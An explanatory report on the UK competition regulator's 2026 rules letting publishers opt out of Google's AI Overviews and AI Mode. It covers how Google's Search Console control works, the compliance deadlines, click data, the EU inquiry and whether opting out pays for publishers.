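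That explains why the CMA avoided copyright, but it reveals little about the default's practical effect. A large newspaper has staff who will find the new control, but the owner of a small recipe site may never hear of it and so stay in AI Overviews without having made a choice.

Publishers also asked for separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The Professional Publishers Association and DMG Media worried that a publisher who felt unable to leave AI Overviews, because they are so prominent on the results page, would have to accept AI Mode as well. The CMA refused, citing the burden on Google and the risk of confusion. Two switches are unlikely to confuse publishers, though the concern would be more reasonable if Google had to add another for every new feature.

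The data has the same problem. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a one-page summary from August, describes figures "aggregated across features". Google had argued that people move between AI Overviews and AI Mode during a search, and that separate figures would fluctuate too much to be useful.

Many publishers wanted to stop Google from using open datasets that contain opted-out articles. They feared that Google could get around an opt-out by taking a copy from a dataset, and pointed out that the legality of some datasets is disputed. The CMA refused because anyone can use these datasets and the rule concerns content that Google collects by crawling. The notes allow only datasets whose content was obtained legally, but they do not say how Google should establish this when the law is unclear. This gap probably matters more for training than for news in AI Overviews, since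 a dataset compiled last month would not contain this morning's article.

Publishers wanted a way to make Google correct answers that misattributed their work. The CMA still thought that handling such complaints could be too onerous, given the size of Google's index. It said the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on AI answers already gave Google useful information, but accepted that publishers could not see that information. A publisher that remained unhappy could withdraw the affected page.

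Withdrawing a page from AI Overviews is a poor substitute for getting an error corrected. If an AI Overview wrongly says that the Leeds newspaper accused a councillor of fraud, the newspaper can opt its article out, but Google can still use any other site's page that repeats the mistake.

DMG Media and the consumer group Which? asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. They doubted that an opt-out alone would get publishers a fair price, and others warned that many publishers would feel unable to use it. The CMA still thought the rule would improve publishers' bargaining position and did not add a duty to pay. It had put off its work on payment for 12 months, but after Google announced in May that it would build more AI into Search, the CMA said it would bring that work forward "if needed".

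The notes allow Google to promote the benefits of AI features and to make deals with publishers about using the controls, so it could pay a newspaper not to opt out.

### Deadlines and compliance reports

Google has to comply in stages. The reporting dates below come from the CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
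| Early July 2026 | Google's compliance plan and the name of the officer responsible |
| 3 December 2026 | All duties except page-level control |
| 3 January 2027 | First report, covering 3 June to 3 December 2026 |
| 3 March 2027 | Page-level control |
| 3 July 2027 | Second report, covering 4 December 2026 to 3 June 2027 |
| 3 July 2028 | Third report, covering 4 June 2027 to 3 June 2028, then one each year |

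The Financial Times, the News Media Association and the News/Media Alliance had thought six months was too long. The CMA kept that deadline for most duties and gave Google the nine months it had requested for page-level control. Directory-level control was due in December, three months before page-level control. During those months, a newspaper could withhold its whole investigations section but might not be able to withhold a single article.

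The first report will cover only one day on which the main duties were in force. It has to explain how Google prepared for that day, but it can't show whether the controls work reliably over time. The July 2027 report will be the first to cover a long period of compliance, including three months of page-level control.

In each report, Google must state how publishers have used each control, for example how many have opted out and how many sites or pages they have withheld. It must also describe its tests, any steps it has taken to avoid bypassing opt-outs, and how it has dealt with complaints about compliance. The full reports go to the CMA, which expects to order Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version, so outsiders may not see all the figures.

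### The fair ranking requirement

Two weeks after the publisher rule, the CMA imposed a second rule that helps sites that opt out. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 17 June 2026, which has the same title as the publisher notice, requires Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Google may not consider whether a publisher has opted out of AI features in Search or of any Google service outside Search.

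The fair ranking rule is stricter than the publisher rule's ban on retaliation, because Google's motive doesn't matter. If Google ranked opted-out pages lower because it decided they were less useful to searchers, it might deny that it meant to penalise anyone, but it would still have taken the opt-out into account. But the fair ranking rule protects sites only in results shown in the UK, while the ban on retaliation also applies abroad.

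Google also must not consider its commercial agreements with publishers when it ranks the ordinary results. It can pay a newspaper to stay in AI Overviews, but it can't offer a higher ranking as part of the deal.

Google told the CMA that it needed time to test new search features before ranking them by the same criteria as everyone else's. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) allows up to six months for this, but exempts Google only from the duty to treat its own products and other companies' products alike. The ban on considering opt-outs still applies during the tests.

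A site might still fall in search rankings after opting out, because fewer people would discover its articles in AI answers and link to them. Google could then rank it lower on the same criteria as any other site, without considering the opt-out. The rule requires Google to announce major ranking changes at least 15 or 30 business days in advance, depending on the type, which may help a publisher work out whether something other than the opt-out caused the fall.

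The complaint procedures are less helpful. One covers penalties that Google imposes manually, and another covers ranking changes that may harm a whole market. If at least 50 publishers give feedback on such a change within 30 business days, Google must pass the details to the CMA. But that procedure excludes complaints only about one publisher's position relative to another's. If Google's automatic systems moved the Leeds newspaper from second place to ninth after it opted out, the newspaper would probably have to take its evidence straight to the CMA.

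The fair ranking rule takes effect on 17 December 2026, two weeks after the publisher rule's ban on retaliation does. Google began testing its opt-out in June, so the first sites used it before either was in force.

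## June to December 2026: the opt-out Google built

On 3 June, the day the CMA imposed the publisher rule, Google announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it was beginning to test a "new toggle in Search Console" with a selection of UK site owners. The setting, which Google calls the Search generative AI control, let a site leave AI answers while keeping its ordinary listings, including preview text, which publishers had previously been unable to do.

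### The setting in Search Console

A site owner finds the control on a page called "Search generative AI", under Settings in Search Console. There is no tag to add and no robots.txt file to edit. Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, lists three options:

- include the site's links and content in AI features, which is the default
- exclude them
- inherit the choice made for a larger part of the site, which is the default for any part that belongs to a larger one.

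When a site opts out, Google stops linking to it and stops using its pages for grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, so the site gets no visits from these features. The features remain, and Google warns owners that content from other sites "may appear similar to yours".

Google may also keep using an excluded site's pages to run Search as a whole, for instance to help its systems interpret the language of queries. The control does not affect AI training, for which Google refers publishers to Google-Extended. A newspaper that wants its articles out of both AI answers and training therefore has to change a setting in Search Console and a rule in robots.txt. The control also does not override a site's choices in services such as Merchant Center, where shops upload product listings, so a shop that opts out might still find its products in an AI answer.

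A change generally takes a few days to take effect. Google says it excludes most content within one or two days of the control going live, but some content takes longer because of "caching and propagation across Google systems". This is much faster than waiting for Googlebot to recrawl a page and read a nosnippet tag, but still slow for news.

Guardian Media Group had suggested that an opt-out might have to reach saved copies of search material. Google's mention of caching in its explanation of the delay is slight evidence that each choice does have to pass through several systems, but it doesn't show how much engineering work that took.

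### Different settings for different sections

Search Console treats a site as a set of "properties". A property can be a whole domain, a subdomain such as a blog, or the address of one section. Each can have its own opt-out setting, and a property without one follows the closest larger property that has one. If the Leeds newspaper wants to keep everything except its news section out of AI answers, it could opt out the whole domain and set the news section to stay in.

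| Part of the site | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole domain | Exclude | Excluded |
| Sport section | Inherit | Excluded, like the domain |
| News section | Include | Included |
| Council pages within the news section | Inherit | Included, like the news section |

The council pages follow the news section's setting rather than the domain's, because the news section is the closer of the two. If the newspaper later changed the domain to "include", the sport section would change too, but the news section would not.

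A setting for the whole domain covers every version of the site, but a setting for the address that begins with "www" does not cover the same address without it. If a site serves pages at both addresses, its owner could exclude one set of pages and leave the other in by mistake.

Different people may also manage different properties, and the owner of a section's property can override the choice made for the whole site. A publisher's head office might believe the site had left AI Overviews when the recipes team had opted its section back in. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*, reported on 6 October that Google had added a line to the help page about notifying owners of the top-level domain when a smaller property overrides their setting. The notification appears on the control page, so owners have to open that page to see it.

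Google's help page lists no option to opt out by country, so an exclusion presumably applies to readers everywhere. The CMA could not require that much, because its rule covers only answers shown in the UK. A British newspaper would be able to keep its articles out of American AI Overviews too, but it could not try the opt-out in the UK alone first.

### From a UK test to every site

On 25 June, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026) reported on the help page with detailed instructions for the control and suggested that the page had not been available at launch. If so, the first testers had little except Google's short announcement from which to learn what an exclusion would do.

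In July, managers of American websites began to find the setting in their accounts, often for only some of their sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* quoted several of them. In August, John Mueller of Google confirmed that the accompanying performance reports had "not yet" reached every domain either, and added that Google shows them only for sites with enough data, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*.

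*Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the worldwide release on 31 August. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) opened with "For real this time" and quoted Google's note that the control had reached "all websites worldwide" by that date.

The test had lasted just under three months, and Google finished the release about three months before the CMA's deadline.

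### Impressions in June, clicks in December

Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes two reports for publishers that launched on the same day as the control, one for AI features in Search and one for those in Discover. Both showed impressions but not clicks, so the Leeds newspaper could see which of its articles had appeared in AI features, in which countries and on which dates, but not whether anyone had visited as a result. The Search report also gave the type of device.

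The chart and the table in the Search report count impressions differently, according to Google's guide, *Generative AI performance report (Search)*. If one AI Overview links to two articles from the Leeds newspaper, the chart for the whole site counts one impression, but the table of pages counts one for each article. Adding up the table would therefore exaggerate how often the newspaper appeared. The table also stops at 1,000 rows, and a large newspaper has many more articles than that.

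Clicks mattered more to a publisher deciding whether to opt out. In November, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that some publishers wanted to see click data before trying the control.

Google began adding clicks and click-through rates to both reports on 1 December, two days before the CMA's deadline, as Schwartz reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (2026).

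Google announced two other measures at the same time. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) described them as still to come. Query groups sort people's searches into topics, so the newspaper might learn that it often appears in answers about public transport, but it will not see the searches themselves. Google says it can't reveal them for privacy reasons, because so many are unique. The other measure, AI impression share, concerns how visible a site is, not how many readers it gets.

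*Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) explains that AI Overviews and AI Mode share one report with no separate figures, so a publisher can't tell which of the two its clicks come from. Discover has its own report. On most of the publisher sites that Wilson-Beales checked, AI features accounted for a large share of visibility in Discover but a much smaller share of clicks. A publisher can now see that difference in its own figures, but the control covers Discover and Search together, so it can't opt out of AI features in Discover and stay in those in Search.

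Alongside the data, Google said that half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. The other half therefore get the same rate or a lower one. Google also counts every site equally, whether it is a hobbyist's blog or a national newspaper. And the overall Search figures include AI features, which makes the difference in click-through rate between AI answers and ordinary listings look smaller than it is, whichever is higher.

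The first outside checks were less favourable. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR In*, reported a check of ten sites in which the combined click-through rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate from web search. Wilson-Beales also found a lower rate in AI features on most of the sites checked, but said the sites were not a fair sample of the web. Neither result disproves Google's claim. Ten sites is a small sample, and if their clicks and impressions are pooled, the biggest sites largely determine the result.

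Wilson-Beales also compared two periods and found that AI impressions in Search had risen on every site, while click-through rates had fallen on most. A site can still gain clicks when its rate falls. For example, one that went from 10,000 impressions at 2% to 20,000 at 1.5% would gain 100 clicks. But the falling rates meant that impressions alone, which were all publishers had until December, were a poor guide to visits.

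The click data still has gaps. Google does not say whether it counts clicks on the news headlines that sometimes appear in an AI Overview. The figures are also missing from the Search Console API, which other companies' software uses to collect data, so publishers have to export them by hand. More fundamentally, the reports count people who clicked in an AI feature but cannot count those who would have clicked an ordinary result without the AI answer, which is the loss that Agarwal and Sen measured.

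### What was in place on 3 December

The CMA noted in its August summary that Google was "already rolling out parts of the control", and invited publishers to describe their experiences of the changes. Until Google's first compliance report is due in January, outsiders have to judge mainly by Google's own documentation and by what site owners find in Search Console. The table compares that evidence with the CMA's legal notice.

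| Duty | In place by 3 December 2026 | Missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out from grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Search generative AI control, for whole sites and for sections | Opt-outs for single pages, due on 3 March 2027 |
| Opt-out from training, and from grounding in Gemini | Google-Extended | Separate choices, which the rule does not require |
| Explanation of the controls and of how Google uses content | Help pages and a guide for site owners | Detail on some uses that continue after an opt-out |
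| Figures on how people engage with publishers' content | Impressions, clicks and click-through rates | Data on the quality of visits; any figures for very small sites |
| Clear and accurate attribution | More links within AI answers, and previews of the linked sites | Independent evidence of accuracy |
| No penalty for opting out | Google's statement that the control is not a ranking signal | A way for outsiders to check |

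The largest gap is page-level control, which is not yet due. Google's help page describes no control for anything smaller than a section of a site. Until March, the Leeds newspaper can withhold a single investigation by adding nosnippet and losing the preview text, or by publishing the article in a section it has already excluded. The second method takes planning, because moving an article after publication changes its address.

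The duty that took effect in December covers directories, so letting publishers opt out by section is enough to meet it. A publisher needs a separate Search Console property for each section it wants to treat differently. A publisher with a few sections can set this up in an afternoon, but one that files its articles by date, with politics and recipes in the same directory, may get little use from section-level control.

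Google had updated its instructions on training well before the deadline. By late July, it was telling publishers on its help page that Google-Extended limits the training of models that write answers in Search. Outsiders can confirm that the instruction exists, but they cannot test whether Google left a given article out of a model's training.

The engagement figures are the least certain part. Google only began rolling out the click data on 1 December, and some sites may not have had it two days later. Mueller's condition that a site must have enough data is a more lasting problem, because a small recipe site, for example, may have too few AI impressions for Google to show a report. There may be good reasons for a threshold, such as protecting the privacy of the few people who searched, but the site's owner would then have to decide about the opt-out without any figures.

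The CMA's summary also lists referral data for judging the quality of visits from AI features. The measures Google announced on 1 December do not provide this data, because they cover nothing after the reader arrives.

Attribution is harder to assess, because the rule requires only "reasonable steps". In June, Google said it had increased the number of links inside its AI answers and added previews of the linked sites. By August, its guide for site owners also pointed to "best practices for accurate attribution". Such advice is useful to publishers, but the CMA also expects Google to explain how it chooses which publishers to credit, how it monitors accuracy and how a publisher can flag a wrong or missing credit. The last item is a modest gain for publishers, who had asked for a formal complaints process and been refused.

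According to the CMA's *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes*, Google must state in its compliance reports how far it has followed the CMA's non-binding interpretation of these duties. The January report should therefore show the CMA, though perhaps not the public, where Google thinks it can do less than the notes describe.

### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in 2025, before the UK rule existed, partly because publishers had no way to keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to a Chinese trade report, CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). The investigation also covers Google's use of creators' YouTube videos to train AI.

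The CMA could write its rule without establishing a breach of competition law, but the Commission has to establish one before it can impose a fine. Fines can reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The maximum would be more than $34 billion, based on the revenue figure that Guardian Media Group cited to the CMA.

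Over the summer, the Commission questioned publishers about the opt-out Google had built, as Reuters reported on 1 September in *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, wrote that the publishers' answers had been due on 28 August and thought those answers might decide whether the Commission considered the opt-out sufficient.

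The deadline for answers fell three days before Google completed the worldwide release, so some European publishers may have had to assess a control that had not yet appeared in their accounts. None of them had click data from Google's AI reports. The Commission will probably have to ask again if it wants to know how the opt-out works in practice.

The control may weaken the case for ordering Google to offer an opt-out in Europe, because publishers there now have the same control as publishers in the UK. It does less to address complaints about the period before August 2026, when publishers had to choose between using nosnippet and leaving Search. Google could also withdraw or change the control in Europe, where the CMA's rule does not protect publishers.

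French publishers have pressed for more than an opt-out. Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July. *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within weeks a press trade association had asked the Autorité de la concurrence, the national competition authority, to make Google pay for the overviews. At the end of October, Rijo reported that five French publisher groups had submitted evidence from the launch to the Commission, whose investigation was still open.

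## Whether publishers gain by opting out

The answer to the Commission's question about the opt-out depends partly on how many publishers use it. A publisher that opts out of AI Overviews by itself loses its links there, while Google keeps writing the summaries from other sites. If many publishers opted out together, the summaries might get worse or disappear, and more readers might click the ordinary results. Economists call this a collective-action problem, because the group could get a result that no member can get alone. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, concluded from Agarwal and Sen's experiment that letting publishers leave "one at a time" would do little to reverse their losses.

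### A worked example

Suppose people run 1,000 searches about bus fares in Leeds, and Google shows an AI Overview on all of them. The Leeds newspaper's article appears in the ordinary results, and the summary links to it too. On Pew's click rates, people would click an ordinary result 80 times and a link inside the summary 10 times. Without the summary, they would click an ordinary result 150 times. The example also assumes that:

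- the newspaper gets 20% of the clicks on ordinary results, with or without a summary
- it gets 20% of the clicks inside the summary for as long as it stays in
- opting out does not change its ranking
- readers who would have clicked its link in the summary do not click its ordinary listing instead.

| Situation | Clicks from ordinary results | Clicks from the AI Overview | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
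| The newspaper stays in | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| It leaves alone and the summary remains | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| All publishers leave, but Google writes the summary from other sources | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| All publishers leave and Google shows no summary | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If the newspaper opts out alone, it loses two of its 18 clicks, or 11%. The last assumption makes opting out look worse, but even if both of those readers clicked the ordinary listing instead, the newspaper would only break even.

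If publishers opt out together, the newspaper gains 12 clicks if the summary disappears and loses two if it stays. Whether it gains overall therefore depends on how often Google stops showing a summary, and the number of publishers that leave matters only if it changes that. If the summary disappears from a fraction p of the searches, the newspaper gets 16 + 14p clicks, which is more than the 18 it gets without opting out once p exceeds one in seven. A newspaper with an exclusive story might gain by opting out alone, but one with an agency story might not gain even if forty others left too, because Google could still use the council's website.

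The result also depends on the newspaper's share of clicks inside the summary and its share of ordinary clicks. A site with 20% of the summary clicks but only 2% of the ordinary clicks would get 3.6 clicks by staying in and 3 if every summary disappeared, so it would lose clicks whether it opted out alone or all summaries were removed. Such sites may be common, since AI Overviews often cite sites that are missing from the first page of ordinary results.

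Agarwal and Sen's experiment is a firmer basis for this calculation than Pew's comparison. In it, searches produced 370 clicks per 1,000 with a summary and 620 without one. Radsch reports that links inside the summary supplied about 7% of the clicks. With the same 20% shares, the newspaper would get about 74 clicks by staying in, 69 by opting out alone and 124 if the summary disappeared. Opting out would break even if Google dropped the summary from about 9% of the searches.

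Neither study was limited to news. Columbia Journalism Review cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that the share of news searches ending without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched. That is a large loss of clicks, but the estimate covers searches with and without a summary, and the loss may have other causes.

Click rates for results beneath the summaries also change over time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) reported data from the marketing agency Seer Interactive showing that the rate for ordinary results rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026. If that continued, a publisher that opted out would keep more readers. But Seer's data is not very stable, since the rate for July 2025 was 0.57% in an earlier version and is 1.8% in the new one.

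### One site's 28-day test

For *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, Shepard (2026) took one website out of Google's AI features for 28 days. The site disappeared from them within an hour, although Google's help page suggests it takes a day or two. It still ranked first in the ordinary results for the search that Shepard used as an example. Before the test, the site had appeared in AI features 500 to 1,000 times a day, about 10% of its impressions in Google Search.

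Google did not yet report AI clicks separately, so Shepard estimated them by comparing the site's total clicks while it was opted out of AI features and while it was included. By this estimate, AI features had supplied about 21% of the site's search clicks. Their click-through rate was about 0.9%, compared with 0.4% for the site overall.

Shepard also found that the ordinary listings got about 2.3% more clicks when the site was in AI features, perhaps because people trust a site more when they see it twice. This raised the estimated contribution of AI features to 23%. But 0.9% of 500 to 1,000 impressions is five to nine clicks a day, which implies roughly 20 to 45 search clicks a day in total. The extra 2.3% is therefore less than one click a day and could easily be chance.

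The 21% is more believable, though changes in rankings or in what people searched for could account for some of it. Shepard had also worked to make the site appear in AI answers, and he warns readers not to assume that the figures apply elsewhere. The test supports the worked example's conclusion that a site loses clicks if it opts out while others stay in, but it suggests the loss can be much larger than 11% for a site that AI answers cite often.

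### What a joint opt-out would need

A joint opt-out helps publishers only if Google runs short of usable sources. The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results* argues that Google would not run short, because it could turn to Reddit, Wikipedia, forums and sites that rewrite publishers' work. Answers might get slightly worse, but not enough to change how most people search. This argument is less convincing for fresh local news, though even there Google might need only one site that had rewritten the newspaper's report.

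Agarwal and Sen think that AI answers may deteriorate if many high-quality publishers withhold their work. Nobody has shown publicly how many sources would have to leave before Google stopped showing a summary. If it did stop, searchers might not mind much. In the experiment's closing survey, people who had seen AI Overviews did not rate their searches as better or easier than did people whose extension had hidden the summaries.

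Even a successful joint opt-out could be hard to maintain. Once every source has left and the summary has gone, one site could opt back in. Google might then write a summary from that site alone and send it all ten of the summary's clicks. The Leeds newspaper would get 26 clicks this way, fewer than the 30 it gets while everyone stays out. But a site with 5% of the ordinary clicks would go from 7.5 to 14. Low-ranking sites therefore have the strongest reason to stay in, and Google might need only a few of them to write a summary.

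Publishers would also struggle to organise a joint opt-out. Millions of sites remain in AI Overviews unless their owners change the setting, and competitors that agreed to leave together might break competition law.

### Cohen and Davies's case against the opt-out

Cohen and Davies (2026), in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, argue that regulators chose a remedy for the wrong problem. Cohen is at Oxford, and Davies, a doctoral researcher in competition law at University College London, was a software engineer at Google until 2022. They see the main harm as Google keeping readers on its results page when it used to send them to other sites. An opt-out lets a publisher decide whether its work goes into the summary, but readers still stay on Google's page.

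They say a competition remedy must match the harm it is meant to end, and that this one does not. That argument is weaker against the CMA's rule, because the rule does not depend on an infringement and an opt-out can serve its aims without restoring any traffic. Still, publishers complained mostly about traffic.

Cohen and Davies also deny that the opt-out gives publishers a real choice. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an extra option makes people freer only if it is worth having. They argue that a publisher that stays in strengthens the feature that takes its readers, and that leaving is "commercial self-sabotage". Their evidence is a Seer Interactive finding that publishers cited in an AI Overview have a click-through rate in ordinary results nearly three times that of publishers not cited.

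This finding is weak evidence about opting out, because Google tends to cite pages that fit the search well, and people would be more likely to click those pages anyway. When Shepard's site left AI Overviews but kept its ordinary listings, the estimated difference was 2.3%. Most publishers still seem likely to lose if they opt out while others stay, but that is because they would give up their links in AI Overviews, not because their ordinary listings would lose two-thirds of their clicks.

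In the pair's best example, a newspaper that has opted out spends years investigating an elected official and publishes the story. Its rivals write their own versions without any new reporting, and the AI Overview draws on those versions and links to them. The newspaper paid for the investigation, but its rivals get the credit and Google keeps many of the readers. The CMA's attribution duty would not help, because Google would be correctly crediting the pages it used.

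Cohen and Davies also expect opt-outs to make AI Overviews less accurate, and possibly politically skewed, if outlets that exist to influence opinion stay in while those that need advertising revenue leave. These risks arise only if many publishers opt out, and Cohen and Davies think publishers have no commercial reason to do so. If withdrawals did damage the summaries, publishers would have the bargaining power that Cohen and Davies say the remedy fails to give them.

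At a minimum, Cohen and Davies want regulators to make Google pay licence fees. Agarwal and Sen are more cautious about payment. It could replace lost advertising income, but publishers also use visits to win subscribers and learn what their readers want. A publisher that relied on licence fees would also depend on Google even more. They suggest that regulators also consider how prominent the links are and where the summary appears on the page.

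### Bargaining power and Google's deals

The CMA replies that publishers can benefit from the right to opt out without using it. According to Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, a CMA spokesperson said after the June decision that the rule strengthened publishers' bargaining power. The spokesperson also repeated that the CMA could act sooner on payment, to ensure a "fair exchange of value".

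In the worked example, the newspaper's threat to opt out would be weak because it would lose 11% of its clicks from those searches, while Google would lose almost nothing if it had another source. Most publishers are in the same position unless they can bargain as a group or the CMA acts on payment.

Google may also have made opting out more expensive. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) cites a June New York Post report that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. If that is right, a publisher with a deal would lose the payment as well as the links. A joint opt-out would also be less likely, because Google has most reason to pay the publishers whose work it cannot easily replace.

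But the reported condition also suggests that Google sees some value in keeping these publishers in AI Overviews. If it could replace them all without losing anything, it would have little reason to make payment depend on their staying. The deals may therefore be an early sign of the bargaining power the CMA described, though only for the publishers that Google chooses to pay.

### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

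In February, Cooper and Arnao (2026) wrote *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services* for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They warned the CMA that giving publishers a single choice over all generative AI features in Search would encourage Google to group features that publishers value with features that replace visits to their sites.

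Cooper and Arnao wanted publishers to control outcomes they could see, such as whether Google quotes their words exactly or links to the source. A publisher could then accept a new page layout that quoted its article and refuse a summary that replaced it. The CMA's draft instead gave publishers control over two techniques, training and grounding, but defined neither. Publishers cannot observe these techniques, and Cooper and Arnao thought Google might call a use "training" to keep it outside the control over Search. The June rule reduced that risk by covering training too, but it still gave publishers only a single choice over features.

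They also pointed out that many people publish on sites they do not run. The Search Console setting spares site owners from editing code, but it does not help someone whose work is all on YouTube.

The grouping they had warned about became a practical problem for news publishers that summer, when Google began placing the Top Stories row inside some AI Overviews. Search Engine Land's *Top Stories roll out in Google AI Overviews* reported that Google had confirmed the feature was fully live for US mobile users. It had reached the UK by 30 July, when Press Gazette searched for "Burnham social care" and found articles from the BBC, the Guardian and Caring Times under the summary's opening sentence.

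NewzDash, which tracks news in Google's results, found that the Top Stories row appeared either inside the AI Overview or separately, never both. Among trending news searches that showed Top Stories, the row was inside the overview in 15.5% of cases in the United States and 17.46% in the UK, according to Search Engine Journal. Press Gazette reported that the share varied by subject.

| Type of news | United States | UK |
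|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 35.1% | 31.5% |
| World | 31.8% | 18.9% |
| Sport | 16.5% | 21.1% |

The row could benefit publishers that stay in, since it shows their headlines, pictures and branding at the top of the page, but it could also make the loss much larger for a publisher that leaves. If the row raised clicks inside the summary from 10 to 40 in the worked example and the newspaper still got 20% of them, it would lose eight clicks by leaving, rather than two.

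Southern (2026) raised this possibility in July in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*, but according to Wilson-Beales, Google had not confirmed it by 1 December. Google came closest to an answer in June, when it announced that sites that opt out "will not receive traffic or impressions" from generative AI features. Taken literally, that includes traffic and impressions from headlines inside an AI Overview. Google's promise not to use the opt-out as a ranking signal would not help these sites when the only Top Stories row is inside the AI Overview.

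NewzDash recorded where the row appears but did not measure what happens to a site that has opted out, so the loss remains an inference, though a reasonable one. It is also unclear whether the CMA would treat the loss as a penalty for opting out or as the normal result of leaving an AI feature.

### Publishers wait for click data

Many publishers doubted from the start that anyone would use the control. Paul Bannister of Raptive called it "nonsensical" in June, Digiday reported. He said publishers wanted to stop Google from drawing on their sites when it writes answers, which the control does. Stuart Forrest, formerly of Bauer Media, feared that hardly anyone would opt out and that Google would present this as proof that publishers were happy. Phil Andraos of Reuters said there was "not enough data" to decide quickly, and expected to run tests.

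Digiday thought subscription and niche outlets might be the most tempted to try opting out, because they depend less on advertising. Some large publishers were modelling what would happen if they left Google's index altogether.

On 30 June, speakers at Press Gazette's AI Summit in London urged publishers to experiment, and the audience heard that it would be a "travesty" if none used the new control. The panel included Owen Meredith, by then at the Daily Mail, and Josh Muncke of The Economist. Tobitt notes that the sponsor was Prorata, an AI company whose co-founder Eugene Huang was also on the panel. Huang called the CMA's decision "pretty historic" but accepted that it did not give publishers everything they wanted.

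By autumn, few publishers seemed to have followed the advice. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, according to Abu-Fadel. Dicker expected the click data to arrive around Black Friday, when publishers that earn money from shopping guides would be reluctant to risk losing visits from Google. Muncke said The Economist had not yet tested the control. Carly Steven, who runs ecommerce at the Daily Mail, gave a reason for staying in: "It does still matter that we’re on the surfaces where users are."

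David Buttle, founder of SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on AI standards, thought Google was trying to send just enough visitors to keep publishers in AI Overviews voluntarily, so that it would not have to offer them anything else. In the worked example, two clicks are enough to make staying in better for the newspaper than being the only one to leave, even though it would get 12 more clicks if the summary did not exist.

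By early December, Google had published no figures on how many sites had opted out. A low number would be hard to interpret. A publisher might stay in because AI Overviews help it, because it is afraid to opt out alone, or because it has never heard of the setting.

The click reports that Google began releasing on 1 December let publishers estimate the risk. Wilson-Beales advises them to add up their clicks from AI features in Search and Discover and treat the total as the traffic "exposed" by opting out. Some of those readers might still arrive through ordinary results, so the actual loss could be smaller. Schwartz quotes Google's statement that its AI features send "billions of clicks" to the web every week, but publishers can't use that figure to estimate their own risk.

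A large publisher could find out more by opting out randomly chosen sections of its site and comparing their total search clicks with those of the sections that stayed in. From March 2027, it could do the same with single pages, which would give it a much larger sample. The results could matter to regulators too. Radsch notes that in September 2025 the judge in the US search case refused to order an opt-out partly because the court had heard "no testimony from a single publisher". But such a test would measure only the effect of one publisher opting out, because Google could still use other sites.
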